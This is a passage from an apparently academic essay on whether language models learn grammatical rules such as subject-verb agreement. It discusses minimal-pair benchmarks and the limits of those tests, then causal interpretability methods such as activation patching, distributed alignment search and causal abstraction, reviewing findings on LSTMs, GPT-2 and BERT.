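The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These two sentences share their first five words, so only the last two words affect which sentence is more probable. The imaginary model passes. If the attractor had reversed the probabilities in the first row, the products would be 0.0008 and 0.0036, and the model would fail.

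Passing requires only a preference. If this model picked words at random according to their probabilities, it would write "is" here once for every three times it wrote "are". Researchers still often treat a pass as evidence that a model has learned a rule. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which presents a test for Quebec French, counts a model as having acquired a grammatical rule if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

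### Early tests on networks

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) introduced this kind of test, using English subject-verb agreement. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of the earlier words. The networks learned a fair amount about agreement when the researchers trained them to predict whether a verb was singular or plural. Networks trained only to predict the next word made far more errors, and the researchers concluded that such training was not enough for learning agreement.

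Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more favourable conclusion about networks that had learned only by predicting words. They tested the networks on nonsense sentences in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". Meaning doesn't help in choosing between "sleep" and "sleeps" here, and the attractor "chair" is singular, which favours the wrong form. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that the network did worst in English, where it chose correctly 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Italian speakers scored 88.4 per cent on the Italian test, only slightly more than the network.

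In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, which extended minimal pairs well beyond agreement. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering twelve areas of English grammar, including reflexive pronouns and the placement of question words. A program generates the pairs by filling sentence templates with words from a list, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains.

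### How more recent models perform

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 models on agreement in 101 languages, using more than 128,000 pairs made by changing the number, person or gender of a word in real sentences. The best models scored about 99 per cent in English. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B tied for the highest average across all the languages, at 90.2 per cent. No model averaged more than 81.1 per cent on the languages rarest on the web. But in 14 languages, a small model trained on that language alone did significantly better than all the large ones. The large models' difficulty with rare languages therefore probably comes more from their training data than from any inability of networks to learn agreement.

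*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested words such as "anymore", which standard English allows in "she does not drink milk anymore" but not in "she drinks milk anymore". These words are much rarer than verbs that agree with their subjects, and the word that permits them, here "not", can be many words away. Gemma 3 27B averaged 97.9 per cent across 33 languages.

Models also do well on the wug test. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Apart from BERT, an older model that failed almost completely, the models were about as accurate as people overall and more accurate in English. Both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus".

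This test rules out a memorised list of plurals, but not much more. The prompt included a worked example ("glorp", "glorps"), and the researchers made the nouns by changing a consonant in real ones, as in "rospital" and "mucumber". A model could have copied the plural of the most similar real noun. Irregular patterns may be harder to extend. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), small transformers learned an irregular pattern of Spanish verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs the way Spanish speakers had in an earlier experiment.

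A more demanding test used a word with no familiar parts. Models usually split an invented word into tokens seen in training, so "rospital" might still contain "ospital". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) avoids this by using a token that never occurred in training. The researchers gave the token an artificial embedding and varied this vector along the direction that distinguishes words beginning with a vowel sound. Three models then translated a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." with this token as the noun. Their preference between "a" and "an" shifted strongly with the vector. The models could not have memorised an article for the token, so their choice must have depended on a property it could share with many real words.

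Some results with invented words are less favourable. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's o3-mini-high that "glart" could be a noun for alien creatures or a verb meaning "please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is then grammatical, because it can mean "glarts that other glarts please, please glarts". The model also accepted the string with an extra "glarts" at the end, which the researchers classed as ungrammatical. But they tried only a few such prompts, on a model from early 2025, and asked it for a verdict instead of comparing the probabilities it assigned to the strings. Many people would also struggle to judge these strings.

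### Frequent words and familiar sequences

If a model applied one rule of agreement to all verbs equally, it should do as well with rare verbs as with common ones. Early models did worse with rare verbs. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen report that one network always chose correctly between "is" and "are" but was right only 60 per cent of the time for "swims", even in simple sentences. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) provides better evidence that frequency causes the difference, because the researchers repeatedly retrained BERT while controlling how often it saw particular verb forms. The model made fewer errors on forms it had seen more often. When the researchers kept the frequency of one form constant and made its competitor more common, the model made more errors on the first form.

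The frequency of nouns seems to matter less. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) found no relation between how common a noun was and how well models handled its agreement, although some nouns were consistently easier than others. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect in small models when it included nouns they had hardly ever seen. From the most common nouns to the rarest, accuracy on agreement fell by 12.6 percentage points in models trained on 10 million words and by 7.9 in models trained on 100 million. Accuracy on the meanings of nouns and verbs fell by about 30 points in both groups, so agreement depended much less than meaning did on experience with the particular word.

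The effect of verb frequency shows that a general rule is not the only influence on a network's output, but it doesn't show that each verb has its own separate route from number to form. A general rule could produce the same errors if it competed with a preference for common words. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives counts from the Pile, a large training corpus, in which "know" is about 12 times as common as "knows" and "understand" about 22 times as common as "understands". Suppose a network starts with preferences in these proportions, and one mechanism multiplies the odds of every singular form by 20 when the subject is singular. The network will then correctly prefer "knows" to "know" by 20 to 12 but wrongly prefer "understand" to "understands" by 22 to 20, although the same mechanism operates in both cases. Real preferences would be less extreme, since a network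 can tell that the infinitive "to know" is not a possible continuation.

Familiar word sequences can also help a model choose correctly. Güven and colleagues trained a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it, so it cannot represent the structure of a long sentence. It chose correctly in 63.2 per cent of their pairs. The twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5 per cent on the pairs it got right and 87.7 per cent on the rest. The difference was smaller in larger models, and Gemma 3 27B scored 96.1 per cent on the pairs the simple model got wrong. Short sequences therefore explain some of the weaker models' success but very little of the best model's.

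*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a similar conclusion about vocabulary. Models did better with grammars based on phrase structure than with artificial grammars based on word position. This advantage shrank but did not disappear when the researchers substituted invented words.

### Problems with the tests

Templates let researchers control exactly what differs between two sentences, but sentences from the same template are not independent tests, because a model needs to handle only the few arrangements of words that the template allows. Tests made from real sentences are more varied, but the training data may include the grammatical sentence and not the altered one. The model could then pass from memory, which nonce sentences are meant to prevent. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian test made from real sentences, tries to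 exclude those that had leaked into training data.

The labels can also be wrong. Warstadt and colleagues had about 20 people judge each of 348 pairs from BLiMP. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that in 19 of them, at most half the judges chose the sentence labeled as better. One such pair was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", where the first is labeled as better.

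Tang and Qu also tested whether language models could replace the human judges. Their main model-based filter rejected some pairs in BLiMP and QFrBLiMP that people had judged as the benchmarks intended. Ten other models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these pairs than on the ones the filter accepted. Removing every pair the filter rejected raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, making them look better than they were. Algayres and colleagues used a large model to filter their rare-word tests, so those tests may be too easy.

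The result can also depend on the scoring method. In the made-up example above, "are" is three times as probable as "is" at the verb, but the whole sentence with "are" is only twice as probable as the one with "is". If "here" had a probability of 0.07 after "is", the model would pass at the verb and fail on the sentence. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to err when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one, although the number of tokens has nothing to do with grammar.

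Tests that ask models to judge sentences have their own problems. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether more than 50 models could tell if sentences in 30 languages contained errors. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which would mean about 68 per cent correct if it missed errors and flagged correct sentences equally often. But linguists had written the sentences to fool models and kept only those that fooled at least two of a panel of five. They also followed official standards and drew on mistakes that native speakers commonly make. The English items include the subjunctive in "it is important that he go", which many English speakers don't use. A model that accepts "it is important that he goes" may have learned how people speak, so the low score is weak evidence against tacit knowledge of speakers' grammar. Burkert and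 colleagues keep their test sentences private, which makes leakage less likely.

### What a pass rules out

Success with new words excludes a list of memorised sentences, but many simple procedures also work for new words. Suppose that "blurks" and "dax" are invented nouns, the first plural and the second singular, and that the next word must be "are" or "is". Three such procedures would choose as follows:

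| Beginning of sentence | Correct verb | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun | Ignore nouns after prepositions, then agree with the last noun left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the blurks | are | are | are | are |
| the blurks near the dax | are | is | are | are |
| the dax's blurks | are | are | is | are |
| the blurks that the dax lost | are | is | are | is |

A test with only the first two kinds of sentence would exclude the nearest-noun procedure but not the other two. All four kinds together exclude all three. A more complicated procedure might still pass by using the noun before "that" whenever "that" occurs, but it would fail on "the blurks the dax lost", which has no "that". Real models may also combine procedures. Jumelet and colleagues found that the best models usually chose the correct verb, but attractors reduced models' preference for it. The intervening noun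 therefore had some influence.

Failures can also reveal a procedure. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) mentions that models in a 2023 evaluation scored as low as 17 per cent on some long-distance dependencies in Japanese. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so those models consistently preferred the wrong sentences. They may have followed a misleading procedure, or the wrong sentences may have contained more probable words.

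### Whether enough behaviour would settle the matter

Someone might object that this only calls for more tests, and that if a model chose correctly with every new word, in every construction anyone could think of, it would be unreasonable to deny that it had the rule. This is right about procedures that give different answers from the rule, since a sufficiently varied test will probably expose them.

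Behaviour can also show that a model's answers must share some causes. Suppose a language has 10,000 nouns and 5,000 verbs. A subject with four nouns, such as "the key to the box in the drawer of the desk", then has 10¹⁶ possible noun combinations, and a list pairing each with every verb would need 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. That is over a hundred million times the number of parameters in a 405-billion-parameter model. A model that succeeds on a random sample of such sentences cannot be storing a separate answer for each.

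But this argument does not show that there is one general rule of agreement. A network could still have separate instructions for each verb, like the twenty-rule grammar in the discussion of Evans and Davies. The 5,000 verbs would need only 5,000 sets of instructions, which a large network could easily hold. Tests with invented nouns don't rule this out, because their verbs are familiar.

Invented verbs would be more informative. Suppose a model is given "the dog glips" and then assigns a higher probability to "the dogs glip" than to "the dogs glips". Training cannot have given it instructions specific to "glip", so it must be using something that it also uses for other verbs. That could be a general rule, or a process that finds a similar verb, such as "slip", and uses its instructions. Both would give the same answer as long as the similar verbs are regular.

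When two arrangements agree on every sentence, more judgments about sentences cannot decide between them, as Quine argued about equivalent grammars. Better evidence would come from changes to the system itself, such as the patterns of learning and loss that Evans described.

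## Testing for a shared cause by swapping internal states

To observe Evans's patterns of learning and loss in a person, a researcher has to wait for the person to learn a word or suffer an injury, but a researcher can change a network directly. The researcher runs the network on two sentences, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and observes what the network then predicts. If one state plays the same role in every sentence covered by a rule, as Evans and Davies require, a copy taken from any of those sentences should play that role in the others.

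Recording a network's internal states doesn't show that the network uses the information in them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories require that a pattern of activations representing a feature carry information about it, influence behaviour in a relevant way, and be able to misrepresent it. A probe tests only the first condition. Swapping states tests the second, and a successful swap also makes the network misrepresent its input, for example by treating a singular subject as plural.

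### Activation patching and the log-odds measure

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The first is the base and the second is the source. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on both and records the activations, then runs it on the base again but replaces the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at "senators" after the fifth layer, with those from the source. The rest of the computation continues as usual. If "are" becomes more probable, the source activations carried information about the subject's number that later layers can use.

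Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds-ratio. For this pair it is

effect = log [ p(is)/p(are) × p\*(are)/p\*(is) ]

where p is a probability in the ordinary base run and p\* the probability after the swap. Suppose the swap lowers "is" from 0.30 to 0.10 and raises "are" from 0.05 to 0.20. The effect is log(6 × 2), or about 2.5. An effect of zero means that the swap made no difference to the choice between the two words. The measure also equals the amount by which the swap raised the score of "are" relative to that of "is".

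A large effect need not change which verb is more probable. If "is" falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and "are" rises from 0.01 to 0.08, the effect is again log 12, but "is" remains more probable. An average effect can also hide differences between verbs. Ten verbs might average 2.5 because each changes by 2.5, or because one changes by 25 and the others don't change. Only the first result would suggest a cause common to all ten.

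Some words need a different comparison. Whether a sentence permits "any", for example, has little to do with how probable an alternative such as "some" is. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore compares the probability of "any" in a sentence that permits it with its probability in one that does not.

### Interchange interventions in Evans's language

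Patching shows that an internal state affects the network's output. To test whether that state corresponds to a particular rule, the experimenter needs a prediction to compare with the result. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes the same swap in the network and in a specified algorithm, and uses the algorithm's output as the prediction.

For Evans's hundred-sentence language, the algorithm needs two variables, N for the person named and P for the property that the predicate stands for, which it combines to say that N is P. The experimenter proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable. In one test, the base is "Fa" (John is bald) and the source is "Gb" (Harry is happy). If N takes its value from the source, the algorithm's output becomes "Harry is bald". The experimenter then copies the part of the network that supposedly corresponds to N from the run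 on "Gb" into the run on "Fa". A structured network should now treat its input as "Fb", which appeared in neither run.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after matching swaps. Evans's language has 100 possible bases, each with 9 × 9 = 81 sources that differ from it in both name and predicate, which gives 8,100 ordered pairs. A fully structured network passes all of them. A pure list network has one state for each sentence, which the experimenter can only swap whole. Copying that state from "Gb" makes the network output that Harry is happy, so it fails all 8,100.

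The choice of pairs matters because if the source is "Fb", copying the whole state also gives the right answer. A list network would pass the 1,000 of the 10,000 ordered pairs in which both sentences have the same predicate (counting each sentence paired with itself). The pair about the author and the senators has the same weakness. Its sentences differ only in number, so swapping the network's entire state would change "is" to "are" even if the network had no separate state for number. A better source would also have a different noun, and the experimenter would check that the base's noun still influenced the rest of the prediction.

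This is close to a direct test of Davies's mirror constraint, because it shows whether the causes of two judgements can together produce a third. It also rules out his speaker with a hundred compartments and shared supplies of nutrients. The flow of nutrients to Harry's row doesn't carry the information that the sentence is about Harry, so copying it into John's row would change nothing. A device that copied corrections between entries during learning wouldn't help the speaker pass the test either, since each swap takes place within a single run.

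Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this kind of matching as an account of what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. Let L be the system and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of L into values of H's variables, and a second map ω translates changes to L into changes to H. The algorithm matches the system if, for every permitted change i,

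τ(result of running L with change i) = result of running H with change ω(i)

In a stricter version, each variable of H corresponds to a separate group of parts in L. When the condition holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail but correctly predicts what the network does, both normally and after the changes. Wright admitted that someone would have to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information, and causal abstraction is a serious candidate for that explanation. However, its content depends on which maps and changes one permits.

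### Distributed codes and the search for a direction

In a network with distributed representations, the experimenter may not be able to swap a variable by swapping units. In the two-unit code described earlier, "the keys" is (3, 1), "the boxes" is (1, 3), "the key" is (1, −5) and "the box" is (−5, 1), and a later unit chooses the verb from the sum of the two activations. To make "the box" plural with a copy from "the keys", the experimenter has to replace the first activation, because the second is 1 in both. To make "the key" plural with a copy from "the boxes", the experimenter has to replace the second, so neither unit works in both cases.

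Swapping along a direction does work. Let b and s be the activations in the base and source runs, and let a be a list of weights, scaled to length 1, that defines the direction. The new activations are

b + (s·a − b·a)a

where s·a and b·a measure how far each state lies along a. With the two weights in a equal, a copy from "the keys" changes "the box" from (−5, 1) to (−1, 5). The sum rises from −4 to 4, so the later unit chooses a plural verb. The difference between the two activations stays at −6, so any information it carries about the noun survives.

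In a real network the right direction is unknown, and there may be thousands of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way of finding it called distributed alignment search, or DAS. Applied to subject number, the search goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a word position, and start with a random direction.
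2. Take a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out which verb form should follow once the source has supplied the number.
3. Run the network on both sentences, swap their activations along the current direction, and let the base run continue.
4. Compute the same error as in ordinary training, −log p, for the verb form that the algorithm predicts.
5. Adjust the direction slightly to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone.
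6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure accuracy or log-odds on pairs that the search did not use.

A variable with many values may need several directions. The search then learns a rotation of the whole activation space and assigns some of the rotated dimensions to each variable. The experimenter originally had to choose how many dimensions each variable got, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number too.

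Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to take two pairs of objects and output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. After swaps along learned directions in the first layer, the network's output agreed 100 per cent of the time with an algorithm that tests each pair and then compares the results. With swaps of whole units, agreement reached at most 73 per cent. An algorithm that stores the first object also gives correct answers, so behaviour alone could not distinguish the two algorithms, but this one's predictions under swaps were no better than chance.

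Their other main experiment suggests that a state can pass this test without representing what it seems to represent. A version of BERT had been trained to judge whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a state that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, again with 100 per cent accuracy. But a further search split this state almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second, so the network had apparently not yet computed the relation between them. In the same way, an apparent state for "plural" might be a record of the noun "keys", and copying that record would change the verb too. Experimenters therefore have to check whether any state that passes can be split into smaller parts.

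### Maps that do the algorithm's work

If the map between network and algorithm can take any form, passing the swapping test means very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network can then be matched to any algorithm for its task. Their main assumptions are that the network gives the right answers, that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for any required output, each layer has some state that would produce it.

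For example, the list network's hundred states can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. A sufficiently flexible map translates the state for "Gb" into "row b, column G" and the state for "Fa" into "row a, column F". Exchanging the rows turns the second into "row b, column F", which the map translates back into the state for "Fb". With this map, the list network passes all 8,100 tests. But the map has supplied the structure, since nothing in the network itself groups the ten sentences about Harry together.

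Restricting the map to a rotation prevents this in a simple case. Suppose the list network has one unit per sentence and answers according to the most active unit. The obvious direction for each name gives equal weight to its ten units. Swapping along these directions lowers the "Fa" unit from 1 to 0.9 and raises the "Fb" unit from 0 to 0.1, so the network still answers "John is bald". No other rotation would let this network pass all 8,100 tests either.

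Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They used texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. With flexible maps, untrained language models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy under swaps. With linear maps, which include rotations, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. The flexible maps had low accuracy on names that the search had not used.

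Restricting the search to linear maps is cautious, and it also fits how networks compute. Each unit computes a weighted sum, so a later unit can respond directly to a direction in the activations, as Davies requires of input structure, but not to an arbitrary property that only a complicated map would reveal. Still, the restriction may exclude real structure. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a network could use several layers to decode that arrangement. Finding nothing in a search limited to single directions is therefore weak evidence that the sentences have no shared cause.

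To reduce the risk of a contrived map, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends giving each variable its own separate parts and changing several variables together, though it notes that these measures don't eliminate the risk. In Evans's language, one could take the name from "Gb" and the predicate from "Hc", put both into a run on "Fa", and check whether the network treats its input as "Hb".

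Even a perfect score may not single out one algorithm, because several can match the same network, as Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Sometimes the algorithms are compatible because they describe the network at different levels of detail. For example, an algorithm with separate variables for name and predicate and one with a variable only for the name can both be true of a structured network. When the algorithms conflict, the experimenter needs a swap for which they predict different results. Quine's problem arises here too, but the experimenter has much more evidence than verdicts on sentences.

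### Swaps that create a new route

A swap can also produce the predicted output by a route that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion with a network of three units. Here is a version for agreement. All three units have the following activations:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
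| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular subject after the swap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Nothing downstream uses unit 1. The output is twice the activation of unit 2 plus that of unit 3, and a positive output gives a plural verb. Unit 2 is always zero in ordinary runs, so unit 3 alone determines the verb. In the last row, the experimenter swaps along a direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 encodes that the source is plural, and the swap adds half of unit 1's change to unit 2, which makes the verb plural. An experimenter might conclude that units 1 and 2 control agreement, though neither normally affects it.

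The experimenter can expose the illusion by removing unit 1 from the direction. Only unit 2 then remains, and because it is zero in both runs, swapping it has no effect. If the network normally used the direction, removing unit 1 would have made little difference, because nothing downstream uses that unit.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* why swaps so easily create unfamiliar states. Suppose all of a network's ordinary states lie within a circle of radius r. Two of them might be (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, all put real networks into states outside the usual range. This is harmless if later layers ignore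 whatever is unusual about the state, but in other cases it can activate a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run.

Rejecting every unfamiliar state would be too strict, since the experiment is meant to combine parts from different runs. A reasonable test is to compare the new state with one from a real run. After the name from "Gb" replaces the name in "Fa", the network's state should resemble its state when it reads "Fb". Grant and colleagues added a similar requirement to their search by penalising states that were far from the average of real states with the right values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without reducing accuracy. The researchers caution that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot exclude them.

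Swapping internal states can mislead even when the pathway involved is not dormant. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine giving a language model an extra unit that registers whether the subject is "man" or "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so the model's predictions stay the same. Swapping states along a direction that combines this unit with whatever controls the verb's number can still make the subject's gender seem to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are". They found such false features in trained models, in tests of agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, so restricting the map does not fully solve the problem.

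The model still prefers "is" after "the woman next to the counter", so its ordinary predictions show that gender does not control the verb. They would not expose a false feature for number, because a search might combine an unused record of the subject's number with the direction that controls the verb, and the result would fit both the rule and the model's behaviour. The experimenter would have to separate the combined direction into these two parts and show that disrupting only the record of the subject's number impairs agreement.

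### Controls for the search

DAS can find effects that have little to do with grammar because it learns from the network's outputs. Arora and colleagues measured this by replacing the verb forms with arbitrary words. In one task, DAS had to find a direction that made the network predict "dog" where it had predicted "he", and "give" where it had predicted "she". No rule of English connects these words, so any success reflects the power of DAS itself.

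In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had an average effect of 9.95 on the log-odds measure across 29 tasks, compared with 3.42 for the direction found by a simple probe. After the researchers subtracted the effects on arbitrary words, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. Most of the apparent advantage of DAS had come from its ability to force almost any output. The subtraction is a rough correction, because the search may use a real grammatical distinction in the model to determine when the model produces "dog". But the result shows that a large effect is not enough evidence by itself.

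Testing on new words shows whether a direction works only for the nouns and verbs used in the search, which would make it closer to a list than to a rule. Kumon and Yanaka report that DAS overfitted in this way on filler-gap sentences. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests its directions on both random labels and new words. The best test for a general rule of agreement uses new verbs. If a direction learned from "is" and "are" also changes "has" to "have", the search must have found more than a way to raise the probability of "are".

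Another check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not make a small random network follow their algorithm, but its accuracy rose when they made the hidden layer many times larger than the input. A large network has so many directions that, by chance, some will produce nearly any effect. A result from a trained model is therefore stronger evidence if the search fails on an untrained model of the same size.

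### Shared activations and shared weights

If an experiment passes all these controls and shows that one direction marks subjects as singular or plural regardless of which noun and verb the sentence contains, this is strong evidence of input structure. It does not show that the network has one rule of agreement, because the activations concern only the current sentence, and any lasting rule must be in the weights that produce and use them.

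Changing the subject's number changes the form of every verb under both the twenty-rule and the twenty-one-rule grammar, so a network could score 100 per cent under swaps with or without a general rule. A network with a general rule might have one unit that reads the direction for number and raises the scores of all plural verbs, and disabling that unit would impair agreement for every verb. A network without a general rule might instead have ten units that read the direction, one for each verb, and disabling one of them would impair agreement only for its verb.

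Different processing may also lead to a shared state. One attention head might bring the subject's number to the verb in statements, and another might do so in questions. If both wrote the same information to the residual stream, a swap there would not distinguish them. Kumon and Yanaka criticise earlier work on syntax for this reason. They patch the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP blocks instead of only the stream that collects them.

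Patching one component gives evidence about its weights, because the copied output replaces what those weights would have computed from the base sentence. If copying one head's output changes the verb in statements, questions and relative clauses, and copying other heads' outputs has little effect, the same weights probably bring the subject's number to the verb in all three. A later step turns that number into a verb form, and the experimenter has to test it separately by patching the components that perform it.

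A transformer applies the same weights at every position in every sentence, so the fact that the same component runs in every case does not establish a shared cause. The experimenter needs to find which weights affect the verb. An MLP block may contain thousands of units, and different ones may respond to different verbs, so a block that matters for all verbs may contain one mechanism or many. The experimenter can then examine smaller groups of units, or alter the weights and look for the pattern of revision that Davies expects of a single rule.

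## Subject-verb agreement: what interventions have found

By Evans's criterion, a network that knows the general rule of agreement must have one state that marks any subject as plural, and one mechanism that uses this marking to set the form of any verb, whatever words come between subject and verb. Since 2019, researchers have looked for both by disabling units, swapping activations and reversing directions. Most networks tested before 2025 were tiny by current standards, so those results are better evidence of what training can produce than of how current models work.

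### Units that remember the subject

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. It has 1,300 units in two layers. The researchers disabled each unit in turn by fixing its activation at zero. Only two units, numbers 776 and 988, consistently mattered when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs:

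| Beginning of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject ("the boys near the car") | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| Singular subject ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |

Unit 776 stores that the subject is plural, and unit 988 that it is singular. Each raises the scores of one set of verb forms relative to the other, for all the verbs in the test. The activity of a third unit, 1150, rises gradually between the subject and the main verb, then drops sharply. This unit has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units, and while it is active, new nouns don't change the number they store.

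Sentences with many different subjects and verbs therefore depended on the same unit, as Evans's criterion requires, but only when subject and verb were some distance apart. In "the boy greets the guy", disabling unit 776 or unit 988 made almost no difference. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that record the number of the most recent noun, and disabling all ten impaired agreement in these easy sentences. After "the boys near the car", those ten units have switched to the singular. Units 776 and 988 nearly always kept the subject's number, as the rule of agreement requires, even when the network chose the wrong verb. The ten short-range units, which follow the nearest noun instead, may have caused those errors.

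### Two patterns in early transformers

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for a similar division in transformers, mainly GPT-2. They calculated y, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They then set one neuron to the value it would have if the subject's number were different, and calculated y again:

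effect = y(after) / y(before) − 1

In GPT-2 and a related model, Transformer-XL, the effects followed two patterns. When the subject came directly before the verb, the effects grew steadily towards the last layer. When even one adverb separated the two, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these models use two mechanisms. A third model, XLNet, showed only the second pattern.

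The two patterns may reflect a single way of choosing a verb. GPT-2 predicts each word from the vector at the word before it. If that word is the subject, its number is already where the model needs it. Otherwise, attention has to carry the number forward. Once it has, a change at the subject can no longer affect the verb, which would explain the fall to zero. XLNet predicts each word from a separate vector, so it has to carry the number forward even when subject and verb are adjacent. If this explanation is right, some sentences need an extra step, but all could share the step that selects the verb form.

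The researchers also listed the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest effects for each type of sentence. In one of the upper layers of GPT-2 Medium, the lists overlapped more for sentence types with more similar structures. Construction grammarians would expect this partial sharing, but the researchers picked that layer because it fitted the pattern best. They also changed only one neuron at a time, which could miss a state spread across many neurons.

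### Telling which noun is the subject

In "the skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater" because "officers" belongs to the relative clause. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested whether BERT uses this fact. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave them eight directions in BERT's activations. They used only past-tense verbs in the training sentences so that the directions would not pick up agreement itself. They then moved the vector for the missing verb along these directions until the classifiers placed it inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, this change should make it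 more likely to choose a verb that agrees with "officers".

The probability of an error rose from about 8 per cent by up to 14 percentage points. When the researchers moved the vector the other way in sentences that BERT had got wrong, the probability fell by up to 16 points. Neither change had a significant effect when the two nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Directions from one kind of relative clause also worked for other kinds, though less well. The classifiers could detect clause boundaries in every layer, but only changes in the middle layers affected the verb as grammar predicts.

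The state that Ravfogel and colleagues altered helps BERT determine which noun the verb should agree with. It is a shared cause for one part of the derivation, finding the subject, and is at least partly shared across several kinds of relative clause. Most of BERT's predictions stayed the same after the change, so either BERT has other ways to find the subject or the eight directions captured only some of what it uses.

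### A direction for number

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used the same method on number itself. They trained classifiers to tell singular subjects from plural ones, which gave them directions b₁ to b_k. If λ₁ to λ_k measure how far a vector h lies along each direction, the altered vector is

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k)

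Setting α to 1 erases the information about number, and setting it to 2 reverses it. When the intervention used eight directions and α = 5 on every word at the eighth layer, BERT's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" fell from 91.7 per cent to 15.4 per cent.

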